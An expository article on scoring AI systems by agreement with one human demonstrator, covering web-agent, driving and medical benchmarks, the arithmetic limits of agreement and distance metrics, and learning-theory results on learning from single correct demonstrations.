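# Scoring AI systems by agreement with one human demonstrator

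## What it means to score a system against one person's choice

A common way to test an AI system is to record what a person did in some situation, put the system in the same situation, and count it right if it does the same thing. Researchers use this method to test web agents, driving software, medical advice programs, and the language models that grade other language models. They don't need a theory of what the right action is, because they treat the person's action as the right one.

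Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) built the *Mind2Web* test from recordings of people doing errands on real websites, such as booking a flight. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to think up errands and carry them out. One sample errand, which ChatGPT wrote to give the workers ideas, was to book a round trip from New York to London in December for under $800. A recording tool stored each step as a pair, made up of the page element the worker picked, such as a button or a text field, and what the worker did with it. It also saved the page as it stood at that moment. The collection holds 2,350 errands on 137 websites, with about seven steps per errand.

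To test a system, the researchers show it the errand, a saved page and the steps the worker had already taken, and ask for the next step. If the worker filled in the destination first and the system chooses the date, the system gets no credit for that step, even if the airline's form would have accepted the two in either order. The researchers then replace its choice with the worker's and ask for the following step. The system's step accuracy is the share of steps at which it picks the recorded action, and it passes the errand only if it matches every step. Deng and colleagues make one exception. Where a button and the text printed on it do the same thing, they accept a click on either. A different route through the site still fails. Three years later, *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the testing of phone agents similarly,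 as a step-by-step comparison of predicted actions with reference actions.

The *demonstrator* is the person whose recorded action, answer or preference serves as the standard. The *agreement score* is the share of cases in which the system's choice matches the demonstrator's or, when the choices are quantities rather than clicks, the average distance between them. The *acceptability set* contains every choice that would be correct or good enough in a given situation. On the airline's form, for example, it includes both entering the date first and entering the destination first. Usually nobody writes this set down. An agreement score replaces it with the demonstrator's single choice, which falls outside the set if the demonstrator made a mistake.

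An *outcome score* depends only on the result, such as whether there is a ticket for the right flight at the right price. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* that tests of agents that operate software mostly use one of these two methods, matching the steps or checking the goal.

Evaluations also differ in whether the system's choices affect what happens next. In *offline evaluation*, researchers score single decisions on recorded situations. In *online evaluation*, they let the system act, and its actions change the situations it faces. Driving researchers call these open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. Offline tests tend to use agreement scores because a recording does not respond to the system's choices and so produces no outcome to inspect, but there are exceptions. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, merges several recorded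 valid ways of doing each task into a graph. An agent succeeds by reaching the end of the graph along any of the recorded connections.

Researchers also use this design outside airline websites. A driving planner is a program that decides where a car should go next. Researchers compare its path with the one a human driver took from the same spot, and the gap between the two is the displacement error. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) call this kind of comparison the easiest way to test a model that learned by imitating drivers. A model judge, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one, earns a point when it picks the answer an annotator preferred.

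In medicine the demonstrator is often a doctor. Déniz, Marcè and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in thoracic surgery consultations*, entered summaries of 81 outpatient visits from one week at a Spanish hospital into a system based on GPT-4. Two surgeons then rated how closely its advice agreed with the attending surgeon's plan on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was 3.67. A score of 2 means a "correct diagnosis" with little overlap in treatment, where "correct" can only mean "the same as the surgeon's".

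Such figures can influence regulators. Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot program, gave regulators data on 500 urgent care cases in which its treatment plans matched those of physicians 99.2% of the time. According to Medical Economics (2026), state officials said this analysis helped them decide to go ahead. The company's scientists have also written a paper on the records of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the system's diagnoses matched the doctors' about 80% of the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Whether 80% is a good result depends on what happened in the other 20% of cases.

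### What a mismatch can mean

The system may have chosen a different action from the acceptability set. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, reviewed a test that other researchers had made from recordings of people using Android phones. For tasks that three strong agents had all failed, they had a language model propose what was wrong and asked human experts to check a sample of its answers. One task was to find a recipe for venison goulash in a cooking app. The recorded step was to type the text, so an agent that tapped the search bar got no credit, although tapping the bar is how a user starts typing in it. Tampuu and colleagues note that a driving situation may also allow several equally correct behaviors, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the penalty on valid alternatives as one reason open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

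The demonstrator can also make a mistake. In another task from the same phone test, the user wants art on the theme of literature, and the search results are already on the screen. The recorded next step is a swipe to the left, which brings the user no closer to any of the results. Leung and colleagues replaced it with a tap on one of them. Previously, an agent that made such a tap would have lost the point.

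Or the system erred, and put in London, Ontario. This is what the test is for.

All three appear in the data as two choices that differ, so nobody can tell the cause from the agreement score alone. A bigger test does not help, because another thousand recordings would make the percentage more precise but leave the same three explanations open. Separating them requires information from outside the comparison, such as a judgement of both choices or a look at what each would have led to.

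Makers of diagnostic tests have long faced this difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the terms sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom a test flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears) for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. When a company can compare its new test only with some other test, the FDA recommends doing the same calculations but calling the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", because a disagreement between the two tests does not show that the new one is wrong. Someone who reads that an agent has a "step success rate" of 50% is not warned that a disagreement with the demonstrator may not be the agent's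 error.

Some mismatches fit none of the three descriptions neatly. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed studies that compare AI advice with the decisions of tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists settle a patient's treatment. (The standard here is a committee, but the logic is the same.) In several studies, the board set aside advice that followed the guidelines, because of the patient's other illnesses, bad reactions to earlier treatment or own wishes, none of which the system had been told about. Its advice may have been acceptable given the summary it received, but wrong for the actual patient. Anyone defining which choices are acceptable therefore has to specify what the chooser is supposed to know.

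A match is open to doubt too, because the system and the demonstrator can make the same mistake. In the words of the FDA's guidance, *two tests could agree and both be wrong*. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports an example. In one arm of the study, an AI system produced diagnoses that the doctors did not see. The system was wrong in 47 of 120 consultations, and in 19 of those 47 (40%, 95% confidence interval 28% to 55%) the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with the system's wrong one. Scoring the system by agreement with these doctors would have counted those 19 errors as successes. The doctors cannot have copied the system, so presumably the same features of the case misled both. The numbers are small, and the consultations were simulated. Among doctors who did see the system's suggestions, the figure was 29 of 51, though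 the difference was not statistically distinguishable from chance. It is still a reason to ask whether a demonstrator was using an AI system.

### The case for scoring this way

Researchers still have good reasons to use agreement scores, and the most obvious is money. Deng and colleagues paid their workers $0.80 for each accepted demonstration, and each recording can be used to score any number of later systems. Online tests take time and computing power at every run. Tang and colleagues give the example of OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer. At 10 to 20 steps a task and 10 to 30 seconds a step, running a few hundred tasks in a row can take a day or longer. Running them in parallel shortens the wait.

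Recordings also don't change. Tang and colleagues point out that many of the tasks in *Mind2Web* no longer work on the live websites. The saved pages have not changed since 2023, so two laboratories that test a year apart can give their systems exactly the same problem. *ElderBench* uses recordings for its offline tasks for this reason, since account state, changing content and login checks on real apps all interfere with the result.

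Testing a system live can also be unsafe. An agent that books flights on a live site buys real tickets. *Mind2Web* had to guard against this even with human workers. Its recording tool offered an operation called "Click (Fake)", which recorded a click without carrying it out, so that nobody posted comments or made appointments on a site with real users. Tampuu and colleagues call it dangerous to put experimental driving systems into real traffic, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) gives safety as the reason closed-loop evaluation takes place in simulation. But somebody has to build the simulator, and the results are only as good as the simulated traffic, whereas a recording of a real drive contains real traffic. In its comparison of methods, *DriveE2E* (2025) faults typical closed-loop tests because people often design the scenarios by hand and the other cars may behave unrealistically.

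An outcome score also needs a checker, a program or person that can tell whether the task was done. This is feasible for booking a plane ticket, but the outcome of a surgeon's plan may not be known for years, and then only for the treatment the patient actually had. The FDA recommends reporting agreement when no reference standard exists and nobody can construct one. Where a checker does exist, it usually scores the task as a whole. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) observes that step-level scores exist only for offline datasets, because a live environment provides no record of which actions were correct. *OpenCUA* (2025) cites the sparse and noisy signal from online tests as a reason for building an offline test. An engineer who wants to know where an agent goes wrong learns more from scores on each step than from a single result of failure.

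The most basic reason is that a competent person's choice is usually acceptable. When Deng and colleagues checked all 2,411 demonstrations their workers had submitted, they threw out 61 and cut superfluous steps from another 187. If demonstrators are that reliable, a match is good evidence that the system chose well. A mismatch is still ambiguous, so a high agreement score is more informative than a low one, and the method works best when only one choice is acceptable. A study of 179 patients with colon cancer that Liu and colleagues describe shows something similar. The system agreed with the tumour board in 70.4% of cases when choosing among three courses of treatment, and in 91.1% when choosing between further therapy and watching. Part of the gain comes from having fewer options, which makes chance agreement more likely, but agreement corrected for chance also rose.

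Liu and colleagues conclude that agreement is useful for comparing models but is a poor measure of their clinical value. Comparing models is probably the most defensible use of agreement. Harmless mismatches with the demonstrator don't change the ranking if they lower every system's score by the same amount. But if they lower the score of a good system more because it chooses differently from the demonstrator, the ranking is wrong as well as the scores.

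### The evidence that bears on it

Which of these happens is partly a mathematical question. Given assumptions about how many other answers are correct, proofs can establish what can be learned from one correct example per situation, but not how often real tasks satisfy those assumptions. Experiments can test whether rankings hold up in practice by scoring the same systems twice, once by agreement and once by outcome. To find out how often the demonstrator was wrong, researchers have to judge the demonstrator's choices along with the system's, ideally without knowing whose is whose. When several people label the same item, or one person labels it twice, the spread of their answers gives a rough estimate of the highest agreement any system could reach, but it doesn't show which answers are right. Since a flawed method may still be the best available, the alternatives need the same scrutiny,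 which includes testing whether a list of acceptable choices is ever complete enough to score against and auditing outcome checkers for cases where they pass bad work or fail good work.

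## The arithmetic of an agreement score

Consider one situation from a test, and suppose that any of a large group of people could have made the recording. Let p(a) be the share of them who would take action a, and let π(a) be the probability that the system takes it. The system does not see the recording, so the chance that both take action a is π(a) × p(a). Adding this up over all the possible actions gives the chance of a match:

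expected agreement = Σ π(a) p(a)

The score on a whole test is the average of this quantity over the test's situations. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for agents that operate phones and websites. That formula treats the recorded action as fixed, and averaging it over the people who might have made the recording gives the formula used here.

The score depends on how popular the system's actions are among demonstrators, not on whether they are in the acceptability set. Because the probabilities π(a) add up to one, the score is a weighted average of the popularities p(a), so it can't exceed the largest p(a). This maximum is the agreement ceiling, and a system reaches it by always taking the most popular action. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, states the same limit as an error rate. When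 scored against one annotator picked at random, no system can be wrong less often than 1 minus the largest p(a).

A second competent person usually scores below this ceiling. Someone from the same group takes action a with probability p(a), so their expected score is the sum of p(a)² over all actions. This sum equals the ceiling only if all the actions people take are equally popular.

Suppose actions A, B and C are all acceptable, and demonstrators choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Action D is a mistake that no demonstrator makes. The second person scores 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Here is how that compares with three systems:

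| Who is choosing | Agreement score | Share of choices that are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 100% |
| A 90% of the time, D 10% | 0.45 | 90% |
| A second competent person | 0.38 | 100% |
| Always C | 0.20 | 100% |

The system that is wrong one time in ten outranks both the second person and the system that always picks C, even though neither of them is ever wrong. A system that mixes A and D outranks the second person as long as it picks D less than 24% of the time, and "always C" as long as it picks D less than 60% of the time.

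A system can agree with people more than they agree with each other, although many researchers have treated agreement between two people as the ceiling for a system's score. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested that belief by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Their two artificial annotators answered yes or no at random, with probabilities that depended on a number attached to each item. A simple model trained on 1,000 of these answers had an average F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators on new items, while the annotators scored only 0.58 against each other. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts both false alarms and misses. The model always gave the likelier answer, like the system that always picks A, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one. Its advantage disappeared when the annotators relied heavily on information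 it did not have. So a system that scores above human agreement may simply be more predictable than people are.

Nobody observes p(a) directly, and estimating it from a few labels makes the ceiling look too high. If three people label the situation in the example, the most common answer gets an average share of 0.66, compared with the true ceiling of 0.50, because small groups often agree by chance. With about 3.4 labels per text and seven emotion classes, Inoshita estimated the unavoidable error at 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method.

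### What the score guarantees

Agreement does give a lower bound on how often a system chooses acceptably. Let e be the probability that the demonstrator's action is unacceptable. In every match, the shared action is either acceptable or not. Acceptable matches can't be more frequent than the system's acceptable choices, and unacceptable matches can't be more frequent than the demonstrator's errors. It follows that

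acceptability ≥ agreement − e

A system that scores 70% against demonstrators who err in 5% of cases chooses an acceptable action at least 65% of the time. This holds regardless of how many actions are acceptable or whether the system and the demonstrators err on the same cases.

Yang and colleagues assume that the recorded action is always valid, which sets e to zero. The probability of a valid action then equals the agreement score plus the probability of a valid action that does not match the recording. The assumption is slightly generous, since Leung and colleagues found a useless swipe among the recorded actions in a phone test. The larger problem is that recordings contain no information about the valid actions that do not match them.

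For the same reason, the score sets no upper bound on how often a system is right. A system that scores 0.20 could be right a fifth of the time or, like "always C", all of the time. A system that is always right can even score zero, if it has found a good action that no demonstrator uses. If one system scores 0.45 and another 0.20, the first is right at least 45% of the time and the second at least 20%, so we can't tell from the scores which is better.

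If a system agrees with reliable demonstrators 95% of the time, at most 5% of its choices can be wrong. But the ceiling on agreement may make such a high score impossible. In the example, no system can score above 50%, so the test can't show that more than half of any system's choices are acceptable.

The score ranks systems correctly if all of them, when they choose acceptably, pick A, B and C in the same proportions. If those proportions are 50%, 30% and 20%, each system's score is 0.38 times its acceptability, so the better system always scores higher. Versions of one model that differ only in how often they choose unacceptably may come close to meeting this condition. Two systems from different developers, trained on different data, may well pick A, B and C in different proportions, and their scores then depend on those proportions as well as on how often they choose acceptably.

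### Distances between paths

When researchers measure how far an action is from the demonstrator's instead of counting matches, an action that no demonstrator would take can score well because it lies between actions that demonstrators do take.

When there is an obstacle in the middle of a road, half the drivers might swerve 2 m to the left and half 2 m to the right. A planner that always goes left matches half the recordings and is 4 m away from the other half, so its mean squared error is (0 + 16) / 2 = 8. A planner that always goes right has the same error. A planner that drives straight into the obstacle is 2 m away from every recording, so its mean squared error is only 4. If the score is mean distance instead, all three planners score 2 m. If 60% of drivers go left, the mean distance is 1.6 m for the left planner, 2 m for the planner that crashes and 2.4 m for the right planner, so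 crashing scores better than passing safely on the right.

The cause, which Bishop (1994) described in *Mixture density networks*, is that the average of several correct values need not be correct. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) proves this for plans. The single prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the valid plans, weighted by their probabilities. If there are two distinct plans, the mean lies strictly between them and so is neither. In the obstacle example, a path x metres from the centre has an expected squared error of x² + 4, which is smallest when x is zero.

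How much this matters depends on whether the plans in between are also acceptable. If half the drivers pass a parked van at 40 km/h and half at 50, then 45 is presumably fine too, although it would count as invalid in the proof because it is not on the list of plans. But at obstacles and junctions, a plan in between can be unsafe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives the example of an unprotected turn, where a car may wait, creep forward or go. A plan halfway between waiting and going could leave the car standing in the path of oncoming traffic.

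The problem is worse when developers train and test on the same kind of error. According to *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025), planners trained to minimise squared distance learn to predict the mean of the possible paths, which may be unsafe. A test that also uses squared distance would then give the best scores to the fault that training produced.

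Distance also takes no account of direction. Half a metre towards a pedestrian counts the same as half a metre away. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, found that this can misrank real planners. They took 151 difficult driving scenes and, with human annotators and AI agents, determined whether each planned path added a danger absent from the human driver's path. The planner with the smallest displacement error (2.44) added a danger in 65% of scenes, while the planner with the largest (2.62) did so in 51%. This reversal is between planners with similar displacement errors. Larger displacements tended to go with more danger within one planner's output, but the relationship was weaker across planners.

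### Scoring the best of several guesses

One common remedy is to let a system propose several paths and score only the closest. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the usual form of this best-of-k distance, which comes from tests of how well a system predicts where other road users will go. The system proposes k paths, typically six, and its error is the distance from the recorded endpoint to the nearest proposed endpoint. *MultiPath* (2019) justifies using this distance on the grounds that a reasonable prediction should not count against a system merely because it differs from the recording. At the obstacle, a system that proposes both left and right has an error of zero whichever way the driver went.

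A system that proposes left, right and four paths into the obstacle also has an error of zero. The score uses only the smallest of the k distances, so adding a proposal, however bad, can lower the error but never raise it. *Social-Implicit* (2022) notes that one stray guess can land near the recording while all the others are far off. *Vision-based Multi-future Trajectory Prediction* (2023) points out that a system can even propose a path that breaks the rules of social behaviour without penalty. The survey also calls the method an information leak, since picking the closest proposal requires knowing the answer.

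*Conditional Flow Variational Autoencoders for Structured Sequence Prediction* (2019) tests how well a method can score without using the scene. Its "shotgun" method uses only the last known direction and speed, and spreads its guesses evenly over a half circle. Going from 50 guesses to 100 slightly lowered its best-guess error four seconds ahead, from 4.4 to 4.3, though the method still used no information about the scene. The gain was larger when the guesses covered a wider range of angles. Averaging over the best tenth of the guesses removed most of the gain from extra guesses, because a system then has to place a good share of its guesses near the right path.

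A car can follow only one path, so best-of-k distance is weak evidence of how a planner would drive. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, draw six paths from each driving model they test. They describe the best of the six as an "oracle selection metric" and use the error of the first path as their main score. Scoring one path is closer to what a car would do, but it brings back the original problem. At the obstacle, a planner that goes left and right as often as human drivers do has an expected distance of 2 m, the same as the planner that crashes.

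Other scores do penalize bad proposals. Knoche and colleagues describe one in which the system attaches a confidence to each path, and any path that ends outside a window around the recorded endpoint counts as a false alarm. The four paths into the obstacle would then lower the score, but so would the safe swerve to the right whenever the driver had gone left. With a single reference path, a scoring rule needs other information, such as where the obstacle is, to distinguish the paths into the obstacle from the safe swerve.

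### Long tasks

A system that differs from the demonstrator only in taste becomes less likely to match the whole recording with each step that offers a choice. Suppose a task has ten steps with two equally good options at each, and a flawless system picks between them at random. Its step accuracy is 50%, but its chance of reproducing the whole recording is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. On a typical seven-step task in *Mind2Web*, with two good options at each step, the same system would reproduce the recording one time in 128.

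If the demonstrators also choose at random, no system can expect to match them at every step in more than one in 1,024 of the ten-step tasks. If they have habits, a careless system can raise its score by learning them. Suppose the demonstrators always take the option nearest the top of the page. A system that has learned this, but presses a wrong and irreversible button at one step in five, has a step accuracy of 80% and finishes about 11% of its tasks. The flawless system has a step accuracy of only 50%, although it finishes every task.

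Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of tasks that an agent finishes when it acts for itself:

success rate ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − agreement − v)

H is the number of steps, and v is the probability of choosing a valid action that does not match the recording, so the expression in brackets is the chance of an invalid action in a recorded situation. C measures how far the situations the agent reaches differ from the recorded ones, and has a minimum of 1 when they do not differ. The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action, and adds up the chances of an invalid action at each of the H steps.

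For ten-step tasks with C = 1 and v = 0, 95% agreement guarantees that the agent finishes at least half its tasks. At 90% agreement the bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing. The true success rate may be far higher, because an agent can often recover from a wrong click and the bound doesn't account for that. For the flawless system that picks at random, agreement and v are both 0.5, so the term in brackets is zero and the bound is correctly 100%. But anyone who knew only the agreement score would have to set v to zero, and would learn nothing about the system from the formula.

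C is also hard to control. In an offline test, the agent never has to deal with the page its own click would have opened. The theorem requires that the agent never reach a situation missing from the recordings, which is a demanding condition on a live website.

### One right answer and a fallible demonstrator

Agreement is a much better measure when each question has only one acceptable answer, such as which of five diseases a patient has. Whenever the system and the demonstrator are both right, their answers must match, so the system's accuracy can't exceed its agreement by more than e. Together with the earlier bound, this puts accuracy within e of the score. If the demonstrator is wrong in 10% of cases, a system that scores 75% is right between 65% and 85% of the time, and if two systems' scores differ by more than 20 points, the higher-scoring one is more accurate.

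A perfect system scores 90% on such a test, because it disagrees with every error. Whether another system can score more depends on the kind of errors people make. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that no system can if the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true answer and the right label remains the most likely. Slips of the pen roughly meet these conditions. A system can't predict when they will happen, so it does best by giving the right answer every time.

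The proof establishes only which system ranks first, not the order of the others. Suppose people give the right label 90% of the time, a common wrong label 8% of the time and a rare wrong label 2% of the time. A system that is right 80% of the time and otherwise gives the common wrong label scores 73.6%. A system that is right 81% of the time and otherwise gives the rare wrong label scores lower, at 73.3%.

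A perfect system may not score highest if the demonstrator makes habitual errors. For example, doctors might recognise a disease in nine patients out of ten but always mistake it for the same other disease in the tenth, who has unusual symptoms. A system that has learned to make this mistake scores 100% for agreement, although it is right in only 90% of cases. The perfect system still scores 90%. The doctors usually give the right diagnosis, but never to patients with the unusual symptoms, so a system can use those symptoms to predict the mistake.

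Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, give a condition that rules this out: on the cases the human got wrong, the system must give the right answer at least as often as it repeats the human's wrong one. Agreement and accuracy are the same on the cases the human got right, and accuracy is at least as high on the rest, so the system is right at least as often as it agrees, with no need to subtract e. The condition is least secure for a system trained on the same people's answers, because it may have learned to repeat their mistakes.

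Xu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on human accuracy. If annotators tend to be right on the same cases, two of them must agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies. With many annotators, their average accuracy is therefore at most about the square root of the average rate at which two of them agree. For example, people who agree on 81% of cases are right at most 90% of the time. A model whose agreement with the annotators' combined answer exceeds this limit is better than the average annotator. From this, the researchers conclude that some models for judging sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another had already passed human level. The reasoning depends on each case having one right answer. In the example with A, B and C, two people agree 38% of the time, so the formula would put their accuracy at 62% or less, even though none of them ever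 makes a mistake.

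## What learning theory proves about one correct example per case

An evaluator who knew how often a system's choices were acceptable when they differed from the demonstrator's could correct its agreement score. A single recording doesn't contain this information, but a large collection might show what acceptable choices have in common. Learning theorists study a closely related problem, in which each case has a set of correct answers and a learner sees many cases, each with one correct answer that a demonstrator picked. The learner must then give a correct answer in new cases, but not necessarily the one the demonstrator would have given.

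*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of information a learner might get. With full sets, the learner sees every correct answer to each training case. With checking, which the paper calls bandit feedback, it proposes an answer and is told whether that answer is correct, as when a program verifies a proof. With demonstrations, it sees one correct answer, such as a mathematician's written proof, and learns nothing about the others.

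In each setting, the learner starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is true. Each rule specifies which answers count as correct in every case. Without some restriction on the candidates, the learner could infer nothing about new cases from old ones.

### Assuming a simple rule for correctness

The usual way to learn from demonstrations is to copy the demonstrator. Developers do this by choosing the model that gives the recorded answers the highest probability, a method called likelihood maximisation. Fine-tuning a language model on example answers works this way. Proofs that the method works usually assume that the demonstrator's habits belong to a small, known set.

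In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) assume instead that the rule for correctness belongs to a small, known collection, and they let the demonstrator choose among the correct answers in any way. They do this because it may be much easier to describe what makes a maths solution correct than how particular students write their solutions, down to the wording and punctuation.

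Suppose a rule accepts ten answers to a question. Even if we assume that a demonstrator chooses among some of these answers with equal probability, they might be using any of 1,023 nonempty subsets. For twenty such questions, about 10⁶⁰ possible demonstrators are consistent with the same rule.

Likelihood maximisation can fail when only the rule is simple. In one of Joshi and colleagues' constructions, there is a single question and two candidate rules, one accepting 10 answers and the other 11. The rules share only one answer, S, which the demonstrator always gives. For each rule, the learner considers a policy that picks evenly among the accepted answers. The ten-answer policy gives S with probability 1/10 and the eleven-answer policy with probability 1/11, so the ten-answer policy has the higher likelihood even if the eleven-answer rule is correct. After 50 demonstrations, its likelihood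 is 117 times that of the other policy.

But S is correct under both rules, so the demonstrations don't support one over the other. If the eleven-answer rule is true, the learned policy gives S 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. More demonstrations strengthen the preference for the wrong rule. With lists of 100 and 101 answers, the policy would be right 1% of the time.

The learner could have repeated S, which is right whichever rule is true. Joshi and colleagues' method extends this idea to new cases by looking for answers that many of the remaining rules accept. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. For each case, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that accept each possible answer and gives the answer with the largest total. It then sees the demonstrator's answer, drops every rule that rejects that answer, and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the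 learner's own answer.

The doubling limits the number of mistakes even though the learner doesn't know whether its own answer was wrong. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the true rule rejects its answer and so doubles in weight. After M mistakes, the true rule has a weight of at least 2ᴹ. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so the learner removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total weight never rises. If there were N rules at the start, then 2ᴹ can't exceed N.

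With a million candidate rules, the learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, however many cases it faces, even though it is never told when it makes one. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), which applies the result to text generation, calls it surprising for this reason. If the learner takes a plain vote among the remaining rules, without the doubling, its mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules.

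For cases drawn at random, Joshi and colleagues obtain a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error rate ≤ (16 log₂ N + 12 log₂(2/δ)) / m

If the learner is choosing among a million rules, about 7,700 demonstrations guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5%. The same number suffices whether a question has two correct answers or a million. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the learner can still come close to the demonstrator's accuracy, but halving the remaining gap may take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

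The method is not yet practical because it keeps a separate weight for every rule. If the rules are neural networks, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave a workable version for language models as an open problem.

### A demonstrator who never shows the deciding answer

The bound is of little use when there are too many possible rules for the demonstrations to narrow down. Hanneke and colleagues construct a collection of rules that no learner can learn from demonstrations, although seeing the full set of correct answers to one case, or checking one answer, would be enough. The answers in their example are only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but the example is easier to follow with a doctor.

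Suppose the doctor can respond to a complaint by waiting, by prescribing drug X or by prescribing drug Y. There are two possibilities:

- Waiting is safe for every patient. Each patient could also take one of the drugs but not the other, and which drug it is follows no pattern.
- Waiting is safe for nobody, and every patient can take either drug.

Because the doctor never waits, the records contain a patternless series of X and Y whether or not waiting is safe. We therefore can't learn from them whether it is. Suppose waiting is safe with probability 2/3. For a patient unlike any in the records, waiting is then wrong with probability 1/3. Drug X is wrong if waiting is safe and the patient needs Y, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the same holds for drug Y. Every choice has a 1/3 chance of being wrong, and more records about other patients don't reduce it.

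A learner that could ask whether one patient might safely have waited would make no mistakes after hearing the answer. If the answer were yes, it would recommend waiting to everybody, and if no, it would prescribe X to everybody.

This doesn't contradict Joshi and colleagues' bound. If there are n kinds of patient, there are 2ⁿ + 1 candidate rules, so the bound allows about n mistakes, one for each kind of patient, which is no better than memorising.

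Learning from demonstrations is difficult because a demonstrator can give only answers that several rules all accept. The demonstrations then fit each of those rules, so a learner can be sure of being right only if it finds answers in their intersection. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this is the only difficulty when every case has at most ℓ correct answers and the demonstrator is always right. Under those conditions, a collection of rules can be learned from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules can be learned from full sets of correct answers.

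The number ℓ + 1 comes from a counting argument. Suppose a group of rules has no answer in common for some case. Take any rule in the group and, for each of the at most ℓ answers it accepts, choose another rule in the group that rejects that answer. The first rule and the chosen ones are at most ℓ + 1 rules, and they already have no common answer. In the medical example, intersecting the rule "nobody can wait" with a rule under which everybody can wait leaves one drug per patient. This drug follows no pattern, so no learner can predict it for new patients, even from full sets.

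Even where learning from demonstrations is possible, it can be slow. If each case has at most ℓ correct answers, the number of demonstrations that suffices to reach an error rate of ε grows like ε^(−ℓ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Hanneke and colleagues prove that some collections of rules need this many. With full sets of correct answers, the number for the same collections grows only like 1/ε. If cases have up to three correct answers, halving the error rate may take eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many full sets.

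Their proof uses a grid with two possible answers in each cell. In the simplest version, the grid might have 100 rows and 100 columns. A coin toss for each cell selects one answer that is correct there, and the demonstrator always gives that answer. The other answer is usually correct too. The exceptions are in a hidden row, where answer 1 is correct only if the coin selected it, and a hidden column, where answer 2 is correct only if the coin selected it.

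In a cell the learner hasn't seen, answer 1 is wrong only if the cell lies in the hidden row and the coin selected answer 2, which has probability 1/200. The calculation for answer 2 is the same. The demonstrator's answers depend only on the coin tosses, so they contain no information about where the row and column are, and the learner has to memorise cells one by one. Covering half of the grid takes about 6,900 random demonstrations, and the expected error rate is then still at least 0.25%.

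A learner that sees full sets needs about 200 examples, on average, to find a cell where only answer 2 is correct, which reveals the hidden row. It then gives answer 1 outside the row and answer 2 inside it, and is wrong in at most one of the 10,000 cells. With ℓ possible answers, the grid has ℓ dimensions, which explains the exponent. Hanneke and colleagues note that other collections of rules, no simpler by their measure, need only about 1/ε demonstrations, so the high number of demonstrations is a worst case.

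They also consider cases that no candidate rule fits perfectly. Suppose a question comes up repeatedly. Two thirds of the time, answers 1 and 2 are both correct, and the rest of the time only answer 3 is correct. A demonstrator who chooses evenly among the correct answers gives each of the three equally often. Answer 3 is the worst choice because it is wrong two thirds of the time, while answers 1 and 2 are each wrong a third of the time. But the demonstrations would look the same if answer 3 had swapped roles with answer 1 or answer 2. If all three arrangements are equally likely, any learner is wrong 4/9 of the time on average, compared with 1/3 for someone who knew the arrangement. This gap of 1/9 remains however many demonstrations there are, because the records don't show whether the demonstrator's answer was the only correct one.

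### When copying the demonstrator works

Copying has strong guarantees of its own. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study likelihood maximisation on tasks with many steps, and assume that the demonstrator follows one of K known policies. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2K/δ) / n

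The shortfall is how much less reward the learner earns than the demonstrator, R is the maximum reward for a task, and n is the number of recorded tasks. If the reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one, then with a million policies and 95% confidence, about 2,800 recordings bring the learner's success rate to within five percentage points of the demonstrator's. The demonstrator doesn't have to be good at the task, since the formula only compares the learner with the demonstrator.

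This formula does not include the number of steps. Earlier analyses multiplied the error by it, because one mistake can take a learner into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes more mistakes. Foster and colleagues avoid the multiplication by counting how many whole runs contain any departure from the demonstrator. They also trained copies of expert programs on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and found that the copies did not fall further short of the experts when the tasks were made longer.

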